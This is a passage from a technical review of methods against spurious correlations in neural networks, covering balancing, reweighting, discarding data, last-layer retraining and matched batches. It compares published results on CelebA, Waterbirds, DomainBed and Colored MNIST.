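Behnam and Wang's method measures how far the representation violates each condition and gradually shifts weight to the condition that the representation can satisfy while still predicting well. It relies on the idea that a representation can meet the wrong condition only by discarding useful information. The method recovered the true structure in synthetic and partly synthetic data, and on Colored MNIST it outperformed methods that use a fixed condition. It requires environments that differ in several ways and assumes that the environment acts only through hidden variables. The method does not use balancing, so these results support the claim that structure matters but do not test Proposition 4.2.

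### Diagnosing what remains in CelebA

With real data, developers don't start with a known causal graph. Schrouff and colleagues use CelebA to show how to narrow down the cause of a failure, with blond hair as the label and perceived gender as the nuisance. In their data, about half of the women and 7% of the men are blond. They tested all models on balanced data. The gender gap is the difference in average prediction between men and women with the same hair label.

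| Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, after pretraining on ImageNet | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
| Original data with a penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

Balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy but left a gap of about 16 percentage points between the worst group and the average. If the label causes the image, the possible explanations for this gap are a second nuisance, entangled data, or a network whose internal features mix hair and gender. The last is possible even when the data meet the theorem's conditions, because balancing cannot guarantee that a network represents hair and gender separately.

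If poor features caused the gender gap, pretraining on ImageNet should reduce it. Pretraining raised accuracy but barely reduced the gap, so Schrouff and colleagues tested two other explanations by applying the penalty f(X) ⊥ Z | Y to the original data. If the data are entangled, the network should rely on X* and do reasonably well in every group. If there is a second nuisance, worst-group accuracy should collapse. It fell to 14.6%, so they conclude that there is probably another nuisance.

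This evidence is only suggestive. None of the 39 other recorded attributes showed a pattern strong enough to explain the result, so Schrouff and colleagues suggest that many small effects may combine or that the nuisance is unrecorded. The gender gap of almost zero could also mean that the penalised network missed blond men and blond women about equally often, as it would if the penalty had pushed it towards classifying nearly everyone as not blond. Worst-group accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

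### Which nuisances to balance

If a second nuisance causes the problem, the obvious remedy is to balance it too. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of groups to balance matters. In their chest X-ray task, the label is fluid around the lungs, and the presence of a pacemaker matches the label in 95% of images of one sex and 80% of images of the other. They resampled the data using many different groupings of label, pacemaker and sex. They did the same kind of test on digits, faces and online comments.

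Label and sex are already independent, so balancing them changes nothing, even though a standard model would do better on one sex than on the other. Balancing label and pacemaker makes them independent overall but not within each sex. The pacemaker then agrees with the label in 73% of images of one sex and 36% of the other, and a network that can recognise sex from an X-ray can still exploit this difference. Only balancing all eight combinations of label, sex and pacemaker removes every dependence.

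Some groupings led to worse performance than standard training. Alloula and colleagues conclude that an accuracy gap between two groups does not by itself justify balancing them, because something else may cause the gap. They found that a grouping works better the closer reweighting its groups can bring the training data to the unbiased test distribution.

Balancing more attributes also leaves less data to train on, so it helps to know which ones matter. A later paper from the same team, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025), varied a group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0 to 100% across four datasets. For age in chest X-rays, the share made no difference. For skin images from one of several sources, accuracy was almost 10% lower when the fine-tuning data included none of them. The effect was larger when the pretrained model already represented the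 two groups differently. This suggests checking a model's features before collecting or discarding data, though the experiments varied how common a group was, not how strongly it predicted the label.

### Balancing every feature of a text

In language, almost every word could be a nuisance. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a dataset should be balanced for every word, so that no word alone predicts the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that this goes both too far and not far enough.

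Balancing individual words across labels is not enough, because combinations of words can still correlate with the label. Suppose the training texts "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data are balanced. But a model can memorise that "very good" is positive and then misclassify "not very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words, then triples, and so on.

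Balancing larger and larger combinations of features eventually destroys the task. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when two bits differ. Each bit is already balanced, but the pair determines the label. Balancing the pairs means adding every pair again with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. In terms of balancing scores, the nuisance Z now includes the whole input, so Z alone determines the label Y and overlap fails. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a useful point exists between the two extremes.

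They also doubt that a perfectly balanced dataset would be desirable, because it would remove reasonable defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else about a situation should assume so. They recommend training on richer contexts such as negation and sarcasm, letting models abstain when a text is ambiguous, and relying less on large task-specific training sets. They agree that models should not use social stereotypes as defaults, and accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation.

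The argument against balancing everything does not apply to a developer who balances one nuisance and keeps the rest of the input, but it does show that the outcome depends mostly on the choice of Z.

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested the proposal in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. They reweighted datasets of sentence pairs so that thousands of words would each be equally common with every label. They then measured the imbalance of 200 random pairs of neighbouring words as the average distance of their label frequencies from the target.

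| Dataset | Single words: before | Single words: after | Word pairs: before | Word pairs: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Balancing single words made pairs of words less balanced in all three datasets, and doubled the pair imbalance on SNLI. On a fourth dataset, MultiNLI, the procedure failed even for single words. Language models fine-tuned on the reweighted SNLI and QQP data were still more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label, although the evidence of bias was weaker than before. This is unsurprising on SNLI, where reweighting removed only 30% of the single-word imbalance. The QQP result is more informative because bias persisted after a reduction of about 70%.

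Other replies question whether every correlated word is a nuisance. In *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), Jacob Eisenstein separates two goals that are easy to confuse but do not imply each other: that no single word should predict the label, and that predictions should not change when someone alters an irrelevant part of the text.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from necessary ones. Replacing a director's name in a film review does not change the sentiment, so the name is irrelevant. Removing "not" often changes the correct label, so "not" is necessary, even though it never determines the label alone. The director's name therefore fits the definition of a nuisance, but negation does not, because its meaning combines with that of the other words.

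Joshi and colleagues tested one irrelevant and one necessary feature on MultiNLI. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks that they added, and the necessary one was the word overlap between the two sentences. For each feature, they grouped the examples by that feature, made the labels equally common within each group, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. With exclamation marks, accuracy was similar in both groups. With word overlap, models trained on sentence pairs with many shared words did badly on pairs with few, although overlap had never predicted the label in their training data. This is a harder test than ordinary balancing, which includes both groups in training. Joshi and colleagues expect balancing to help with necessary features too, but because it gives the model more examples of rare combinations, such as positive reviews that contain a negation.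 For these features, making the label independent of the feature is not enough, because the model also needs enough examples of those combinations to learn what they mean.

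## How resampling, weighting and discarding data affect neural networks

Once a developer has chosen which nuisance to balance, they can repeat rare examples, give them a larger weight in the loss, or discard common examples until the rare ones are no longer rare. Matching on a balancing score is a form of repetition, because the same rare example is paired with many anchors.

For a fixed classifier, weighting, repeating and discarding images all give the same expected average loss. Take the thousand red and green images, and let L₁ to L₄ be the classifier's average losses in the four cells of class and colour. Weighting gives each cell the same total weight, so the overall average is (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄)/4. Repetition draws images in proportion to these weights, so its expected average is the same. Discarding keeps all 100 images in each small cell and a random 100 of the 400 in each large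 one. The expected average loss on a random 100 equals the average over all 400, so the expected overall average is also (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄)/4.

Training, however, fits the classifier to the particular images in the sample instead of starting from a fixed one, and a large network has enough parameters to learn each image individually.

### Why weights fade during training

A model that uses only colour must give all 500 red images the same probability of class 1. The best value is 0.8 without weights and 0.5 with them. A network that can distinguish every image can instead give each correct label a probability close to 1, which makes every loss close to zero whatever the weights.

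Many different networks reach a loss near zero, so the training algorithm determines which of them results. For linear classifiers on data that a linear rule can separate perfectly, gradient descent on the usual loss approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. The loss of a correctly classified example shrinks roughly as exp(−s·d), where d is its distance from the boundary and s is the overall size of the parameters, which keeps growing. With a weight w, this becomes

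w · exp(−s·d) = exp(−s · (d − log(w)/s))

Giving an example weight w therefore has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by log(w)/s. The rare images have four times the weight of the common ones, so the relative shift is log(4)/s, or 1.39/s. This is 0.14 when s = 10 and 0.014 when s = 100, and it approaches zero as s grows. Discarding data can move the boundary permanently, because it removes some of the examples that determine the boundary's position.

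Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether deep networks behave the same way. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. This comparison is somewhat uneven because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine runs, which removes much of the random variation.

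The effect of weighting can take many epochs to fade. Developers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but in a test on paraphrases, the predictions of the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 epochs to settle.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect of the weights. This fits the formula because the penalty stops s from growing. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not penalise large parameters and restored none of the effect. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also kept some effect, for reasons that remain unclear. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the predictions shifted towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the shift.

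These experiments used weights that depended only on the class and did not involve a known nuisance, so they test the mechanism but not its effect on spurious correlations. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the mechanism formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, through the behaviour of gradient descent and margins. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments and again found that the effect of weighting fades. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still improve generalisation when training stops after a finite number of steps, depending on how they affect the margin and how well they match the training data to the target distribution.

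### Which examples a large network memorises

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied the same problem with a nuisance present. They weighted CelebA so that every combination of hair colour and gender counted equally, then trained networks of increasing width. The narrowest network did not fit all the training images and had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. The widest networks fitted every training image and had higher average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was below 40%.

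Their explanation is that a large network tends towards the solution that requires it to memorise the fewest examples. To memorise an example is to fit it through details that do not help with any other. A network that relies on colour must memorise every image whose colour disagrees with its class, and a network that relies on shape must memorise every image with a misleading shape. In the red and green collection, where shape is right 75% of the time, the counts are as follows:

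| | Distinct images | Exceptions to the colour rule | Exceptions to the shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating or weighting | 1,000 | 200 | 250 |
| Discarding | 400 | 200 | 100 |

Repeating or weighting examples does not change the number of distinct exceptions, so relying on colour still requires less memorisation than relying on shape. Discarding examples reverses this. If colour had agreed with the class only 70% of the time, it would have had 300 exceptions, and relying on shape would have required less memorisation from the start. Memorisation is therefore a problem mainly when the nuisance predicts the label better than the features that define the label do.

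Discarding data worked well in the experiments. A large network trained on 3.4% of CelebA, with equal numbers from each group, reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, about 10 points higher than that of the best weighted network trained on all the data. The average accuracy was almost the same.

Sagawa and colleagues also prove that, for a linear model with many noise features, the maximum-margin classifier can misclassify at least two thirds of the worst group. The theorem applies only if exceptions make up at most 1 in 2,001 examples, compared with 1 in 20 in Waterbirds. Their simulations, in which 1 in 10 examples was an exception, are closer to real datasets. In these simulations, the best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while very large models had about 45%. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better than small ones.

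Later results with pretrained networks are more favourable to large models. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable form of class balancing, larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy. The gains were up to 12 points among networks that fitted every training example and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form, increasing the size either had no effect on worst-group accuracy or reduced it. Even the largest of these networks is small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in recent models.

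### Why the extremes of the data matter

Discarding data usually makes a classifier less accurate, but it can reduce error on the worst-performing group. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain this through the most extreme examples of each class. In one dimension, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the upper class. A larger sample usually has more extreme values, so the boundary shifts towards the smaller class.

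Suppose class 0 has 10,000 examples with mean −4 and class 1 has 100 examples with mean 4, both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The highest example of class 0 is typically near −0.15 and the lowest of class 1 near 1.49, which puts the boundary halfway between them, at about 0.67. Cutting class 0 to 100 examples typically lowers its highest value to near −1.49 and moves the boundary close to 0, which reduces the error rate on class 1 from about 0.04% to 0.003%. Weighting would not help, because it does not move the extreme examples.

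If each class is spread uniformly over a fixed range, even a small sample nearly reaches the ends of the range, so discarding data makes no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove both results, along with versions for unequal groups within equal classes, where the boundary tilts instead of shifting. They call the harmful case heavy-tailed, but it depends on the extremes continuing to grow with the sample size, so their theorems also cover the normal distribution, which statisticians usually call light-tailed.

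Real training may stop well before it reaches the maximum-margin classifier. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, trained the last layer of several networks for ten times the usual number of steps without converging to it. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. The theory describes the direction in which training moves, but it may not predict the result of a run of normal length.

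### Repetition and discarding in practice

Idrissi and colleagues also tested more complex methods on their four datasets. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which keeps increasing the weight of the groups with the highest losses, had the highest average worst-group accuracy. Its lead came entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding data until all groups were the same size averaged 82.2%, compared with 81.3% for group DRO, and took much less computing time.

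These results depend on how the developer chooses the settings and when training stops. The table gives average worst-group accuracy with the best settings, without early stopping or strong weight decay (a form of L2 regularisation), and with settings chosen by average accuracy. Choosing settings by average accuracy does not require records of the nuisance.

| | Best settings | Weak regularisation | Chosen by average accuracy |
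|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5% | 64.1% | 57.9% |
| Repeating rare groups | 78.4% | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| Discarding from common groups | 78.8% | 77.3% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% | 65.6% |

With weak regularisation, repeating examples loses 12 points, while discarding them loses only 1.5. Choosing models by average accuracy gives worse results for every method, because using the nuisance raises average accuracy on familiar data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression models, in which relying on the spurious feature can lower the test loss as long as the correlation holds.

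Idrissi and colleagues suggest that early stopping makes repeating rare images similar to discarding common ones, since the network sees only some of the common images before it stops. For CelebA, they estimate that the network has seen 44% of the common images after three epochs. However, if an epoch has as many draws as there are training images, their formula gives 44% after one epoch and 83% after three. The network also sees each image of a blond man about 29 times per epoch. Early stopping may therefore help mainly by limiting how often the network sees the rare images.

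LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes of CelebA and CivilComments by repeating, weighting or discarding examples, and trained networks without early stopping until they fitted almost all the data. With repetition and weighting, worst-group accuracy rose at first, then collapsed to a level no better than without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the rare group within the smaller class, such as blond men in CelebA. Stopping training at a well-chosen earlier point appeared to prevent the collapse.

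They also propose a mixture of the two approaches, which discards examples from the larger classes until the classes reach a moderate ratio, then repeats examples from the smaller classes to make up the remaining difference. A ratio of 2 to 1 worked best on Waterbirds (81.1% worst-group accuracy) and 3 to 1 on CivilComments (77.6%). On CelebA, discarding alone worked best (74.1%). Choosing the method by worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels, led to the same choices as using recorded groups. This choice involved far fewer options than the full search over settings by Idrissi and colleagues, so it does not show that group records are unnecessary in general.

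The collapse also occurred when Hill and colleagues balanced all combinations of label and nuisance instead of only the classes. Repetition and weighting both led to a large drop in worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments, and weighting also failed on MultiNLI.

The difference between repeating and discarding data can almost disappear when the version of the model is selected carefully. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on three text datasets that each combined two sources, and for every run kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. In training, the positive label made up about 80% of one source and 20% of the other, as in the red and green images, and the test reversed these proportions. Worst-group accuracy averaged 57% for standard training, 64% for repetition and 65% for discarding. The difference between repetition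 and discarding was smaller than the variation between runs. Early stopping does not replace balancing, because even choosing the stopping point on the test data would not have brought the accuracy of standard training close to its level on familiar data.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer is a linear classifier that uses the features computed by the earlier layers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, start from the premise that standard training learns features of both the label and the nuisance, and that the last layer relies too much on the nuisance. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

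1. Train the whole network in the standard way, then freeze every layer except the last.
2. Take labelled examples that the network has not seen, with recorded nuisances, and discard some until every group has the same size.
3. Fit a new last layer to these examples.

Ghaznavi and colleagues found this method very effective with recorded groups. It needs few nuisance records and little computation, but it can't supply features that the network failed to learn. In Tan and colleagues' text experiments, it reached only 60%, less than training the whole network on balanced data.

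A 2023 study reported that, unexpectedly, retraining the last layer on held-out data could help even when those data were as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to the class average. The common group would dominate this average and bias the last layer, while the features of held-out examples would stay varied and allow a fairer fit. But they found no clear sign of neural collapse on any of four datasets, even after training for more than three times the usual number of steps.

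They then varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the common ones, separately for the first stage and the retraining, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. A retrained last layer also had about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at the same ratio. Across the ratios, the two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, though each correlation was computed from only five ratios, and they were less consistently related on CelebA. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

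This explains the earlier result. On Waterbirds, the held-out data in the 2023 study came from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the first-stage networks used repetition, which lowered their accuracy and left more room for improvement.

The features can remain useful after such a decline. On CelebA, weighting the classes gave very poor results, but retraining the last layer of the same network with balanced classes brought worst-group accuracy back to the level of the best fully trained network. The damage therefore seems to be mostly in the last layer. The balancing method still matters during retraining. When Hill and colleagues balanced the groups of CelebA, discarding data consistently worked better than repeating or weighting it.

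### Which examples to keep

The examples to discard are usually chosen at random, but developers who want to save computation often keep the most informative examples, a subset called a coreset. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five difficulty scores and several selection rules on ten datasets in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. One score, EL2N, measures how far a trained model's predicted probabilities are from the correct label. Examples that conflict with the nuisance tend to score high, so keeping the high-scoring ones weakens the spurious correlation.

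Bias was measured as the largest ratio p(Z|Y)/p(Z) across all labels Y and nuisance values Z, which is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in the red and green images. On a dataset of cars photographed alongside other objects, keeping only the most difficult 10% of images lowered this ratio to 1.54, compared with 1.92 for a random 10% and 2.0 for the easiest 10%. Scores based on distances between pretrained features barely changed the ratio.

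Less bias did not always lead to better worst-group accuracy. The table shows results from keeping 40% of the data. The last two columns use EL2N.

| | Random | Groups as equal as possible | Most difficult | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

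Choosing difficult examples helped on the first two datasets and hurt on the others. It also worked poorly for very small subsets, even on datasets where it helped at 40%. To separate difficulty from balance, Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets of Waterbirds and the car images with identical numbers from each group. Choosing the hardest examples within each group gave lower accuracy than choosing at random, although the bias was the same. The hardest examples include mislabelled and highly unusual ones, and leaving out the hardest 3% improved several of the smallest subsets.

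Discarding data can also lead to repetition. Dharmasiri and colleagues kept the number of training steps constant, so a network trained on 2% of the data saw each image 50 times as often as one trained on all of it. In a small balanced subset, every example is repeated equally often, but a network can still overfit the subset if it trains for a long time.

### What matched batches require

The guarantees for balanced data apply to a classifier that learns pᴮ(Y | X), the label probabilities in the balanced distribution. For the red and green images, this classifier has a loss of 0.56, so a network whose training loss is close to zero has not learned these probabilities, even if every batch was perfectly balanced. When the input nearly determines the label, as in most photographs of animals, the best possible loss is also close to zero. A low training loss is then not a warning sign, and detecting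 memorisation requires held-out data.

Full matching repeats some images many times. If gender is the nuisance in CelebA and each image serves as an anchor once, each blond man appears about 49 times and each non-blond man about once. The class balancing that led to collapse drew each blond image only 5.7 times as often as each non-blond image. Matched batches are therefore likely to need early stopping or strong weight decay whenever the network can fit all its training examples. Pretraining does not remove this need, since the networks that collapsed in LaBonte and colleagues' experiments were all pretrained.

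Early stopping needs a signal other than average accuracy. One option is to set some images aside before matching, match them separately, and stop when accuracy on this set is highest. If the estimated balancing scores are wrong, this set will have the same remaining correlation as the training batches, so a validation set with recorded nuisances is more reliable, even if it is small.

If the network has already learned good features, a developer can use matched data to retrain only the last layer. Alternatively, a developer could adapt the mixture of discarding and repetition. If they kept only three other men for each blond man before matching, each blond man would appear 4 times instead of 49. The batches would contain fewer men but would still be balanced. LaBonte and colleagues tested the mixture only for balancing classes, so its benefit for matched batches is an extrapolation.

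## Measured results on images, hospital data and text

DomainBed is a standard benchmark for out-of-distribution generalisation. It consists of seven image collections, each with several environments. A network trains on all but one of a collection's environments, and its score is its accuracy on the one left out. The result for a collection is the average score over all choices of the left-out environment.

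Wang and colleagues used DomainBed to compare matched batches with random ones, running each experiment with three random seeds. They combined both kinds of batch with four training methods:

- standard training
- IRM, which looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every environment
- group DRO, which here increases the weight of the environments with the highest losses
- CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of the network's features similar across environments

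Most settings came from DomainBed's search, which used random batches, so they do not favour matching. Matching has an extra setting, the number of partners a, which was chosen by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments.

| Accuracy | Standard, random | Standard, matched | CORAL, random | CORAL, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5% | 60.1% | 51.5% | 66.6% |
| RotatedMNIST (digits at six angles) | 98.0% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
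| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 77.5% | 76.1% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| PACS (four image styles) | 85.5% | 86.1% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| OfficeHome (four image styles) | 66.5% | 67.1% | 68.7% | 69.6% |
| TerraIncognita (four wildlife cameras) | 46.1% | 48.0% | 47.6% | 47.0% |
| DomainNet (six image styles) | 40.9% | 42.6% | 41.5% | 43.9% |
| Average | 66.6% | 68.2% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Average without Colored MNIST | 69.1% | 69.6% | 70.1% | 70.2% |

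CORAL with matched batches had the highest average in a comparison that included 20 published baselines. Matching raised the overall average by 1.6 points for standard training and 2.2 points for CORAL, but most of the improvement comes from Colored MNIST, where the spurious correlation is artificial. Without Colored MNIST, the gains are 0.5 and 0.1 points.

Without Colored MNIST, the gains are 0.8 points for IRM and 1.6 points for group DRO, mostly because of DomainNet. On that dataset, matching raised IRM from 33.9% to 40.5% and group DRO from 33.3% to 40.8%. Standard training with random batches already scores 40.9% there, so matching mainly recovered the accuracy these two methods had lost.

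### Reversed colours

The improvement on Colored MNIST comes almost entirely from one environment, in which colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

| Accuracy with reversed colours | Random batches | Matched batches |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 10.0% | 37.6% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 31.1% |
| Group DRO | 10.0% | 17.0% |
| CORAL | 9.9% | 57.2% |

With random batches, all four methods score about 10%, which is what a rule based only on colour would achieve. Matched batches raise all four scores, but only CORAL gets above the 50% expected from guessing, and it is still far from the 75% achievable from shape alone. Model selection explains little of this shortfall for standard training and CORAL. When Wang and colleagues selected models by their accuracy on the test environment, matched batches reached 38.4% with standard training and 60.5% with CORAL. IRM with matched batches improved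 much more, from 31.1% to 69.7%, but the 69.7% had a standard deviation of 16.5 points across seeds, and IRM with random batches also reached 58.5% under the same selection.

In the other two environments, standard training already scored 71.7% and 72.9%, and matching lowered these scores slightly. In these cases, the training environments have opposite colour correlations that nearly cancel, as in Li and Xie's experiments, so there is little correlation to remove. The reversed environment is one of three in its collection, and there are seven collections, so it makes up 1/21 of the overall average. But it accounts for 1.3 of the 1.6 points gained with standard training and the entire gain with CORAL.

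### The less artificial collections

DomainNet provides the best evidence outside Colored MNIST, because matching raised accuracy in all six styles with both standard training and CORAL. TerraIncognita is closer to the example of cows on pasture, because each camera photographs animals against a fixed background. Matching raised accuracy there by 1.9 points with standard training and lowered it by 0.6 with CORAL. The results for standard training varied by about 1.8 points between seeds, so the effect is unclear.

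In RotatedMNIST, all the digits in an environment have the same rotation and the classes are about equally common, so the angle never predicts the label and there was no spurious correlation to correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that matching only added noise to a task on which accuracy was already 98%. As explained earlier, they attribute the loss on VLCS to the small number of latent dimensions, and the gains on OfficeHome and DomainNet to the large number of classes.

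Class balancing could also explain the gains on PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. All images in an environment share a style, so style cannot distinguish the classes within it. If style were the only nuisance, every image in an environment would have the same balancing score, and the algorithm would choose partners at random from the other classes. Full matching would then be the same as class balancing within each environment. The published experiments compare matched batches only with random ones, so they do not show whether the balancing score adds anything on these datasets. This doubt does not apply to Colored MNIST, where the two classes are already about equal in size.

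A method that assumes the image causes the label scored 84.4% on PACS and 64.2% on OfficeHome. Wang and colleagues also take these weaker results as support for their causal graph. But CORAL with random batches, which assumes no causal graph, scored 86.2% and 68.7%, so the weaker results could easily have another cause.

### Ten digits and ten colours

Matching worked much better on a version of Colored MNIST with ten classes and ten colours. It raised the accuracy of standard training from 14.3% to 69.8% and that of CORAL from 13.1% to 70.1%, again with a ceiling of 75%.

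The description of this dataset appears to have its probabilities reversed. Wang and colleagues write that an image gets its label's colour with probability e, where e is 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 in the test. Colour would then be almost useless in training and a very good clue in the test, so a trained network would learn to use shape and would not score 14.3%. The dataset comes from *Predict then Interpolate* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2021), which constructs the unreliable feature in a small example by flipping the label with a given probability, so a low value means strong agreement. If e is read the same way, colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test, which fits the measured accuracies.

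Matching may also work better with ten classes because of the label. In the two-class version, the latent variables must also describe the digit's shape. With ten classes, the label usually identifies the digit, so the latent variables can describe colour and handwriting. The ten-class model also had 16 latent dimensions instead of 3.

Matching did only slightly better than the method of Bao and colleagues, which scored 69.7% on the same task without a model of the nuisance. Their method applies a classifier trained in one environment to images from another and uses its mistakes to find the correlations that changed. It then trains a new classifier to do well on different mixtures of the images that the first classifier got right and wrong.

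### Varying the degree of balance

In one of three further tests on the ten-class data with standard training, Wang and colleagues used the true colour as the balancing score, which avoided the errors of an estimated nuisance. For each anchor, they added nine images of the same colour. With probability β these had the nine other labels, and otherwise they all had the anchor's label. The remaining imbalance is therefore 1 − β. Accuracy in the test environment increased with β, as the theory predicts.

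In another test, they used estimated scores and varied a. As a increased, accuracy rose, levelled off, and then declined slightly. They attribute the decline to poor matches and used a = 4 for their main results.

A calculation shows why a few partners can be enough. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images on average. If the other nine labels share the remaining 15% equally, a colour favours its own label over any other by 51 to 1. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, which gives odds of 27 to 1, so the best classifier follows colour when the two disagree. With one partner per anchor and exact matches, the odds from colour fall to about 7 to 1, and the best classifier follows shape. More partners would weaken the colour clue further without changing the best classifier's predictions.

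The last test varied how often colour disagreed with the label in the test environment, from 10% to 90%. Accuracy fell in a straight line with random batches but hardly changed with matched batches. Any fixed classifier would produce a straight line, because the test only changes the proportions of images whose colour agrees with the label and images whose colour does not. The slope is the difference in accuracy between these two kinds of image. A nearly flat line therefore means that the classifier does about equally well on both, which is direct evidence that it has stopped relying on colour.

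### Gains in self-supervised learning

Qiang and colleagues report that matched batches improved a wide range of self-supervised methods. As explained earlier, though, their proof does not show that the batches follow a balanced distribution. The table gives their results for SimCLR, a contrastive method. The usual test after self-supervised training is to freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its features.

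| Accuracy of SimCLR | Random batches | Matched batches |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 70.15% | 73.32% |
| PACS, mean of four styles | 83.3% | 86.2% |
| PACS, style absent from training | 74.3% | 79.2% |
| Waterbirds, average | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 19.2% | 24.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 12.7% | 23.5% |

(The paper prints PACS averages of 80.7% and 85.0%, which do not equal the means of its four columns. The means in the table give a gain of 2.9 points instead of 4.3. For BYOL, another self-supervised method, the columns give a rise from 78.9% to 81.7%, where the paper prints 74.2% and 78.9%.)

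ImageNet-100 is a set of photographs from 100 classes. All seven methods that the researchers tested with both kinds of batch scored higher on it with matched batches, by 1.2 to 3.2 points. This shows that matching can produce more useful features for familiar images, but not that the network relies less on spurious correlations. The training and test photographs come from the same collection, so if cows usually stand on pasture in the training photographs, they also do in the test photographs, and recognising pasture helps on the test. Colour helped in the same way in the red and green example, where removing the reliance on it lowered accuracy on familiar data from 80% to 75%.

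Matching might improve the features simply by making the training task harder, because the images in each batch are similar and the network needs finer details to tell them apart. A comparison with batches of similar images chosen in some other way would help to separate this explanation from the removal of spurious correlations. Qiang and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from the VAE itself. A classifier that used the VAE's features reached only 35.4%, and SimCLR reached 68.7% when it started from the VAE's parameters, so the extra network does not explain the gain.

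The more relevant tests are those in which the correlation changes. On PACS, SimCLR improved most on the style that was absent from training. On OfficeHome, it improved for all 12 pairs of training and test styles, by an average of 2.9 points. It also improved on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, but the final scores are poor. Accuracy on Waterbirds' worst group rose by 5.7 points to 24.9%, while guessing between the two classes would give 50%. Accuracy on Colored MNIST, which here has ten classes and about 10% random labels, rose by 10.8 points to 23.5%, far below what the digits' shapes allow. Some of the remaining error may come from the linear classifier. If it is trained on images with the original colour correlation, it can rely on colour even when the features also describe shape.

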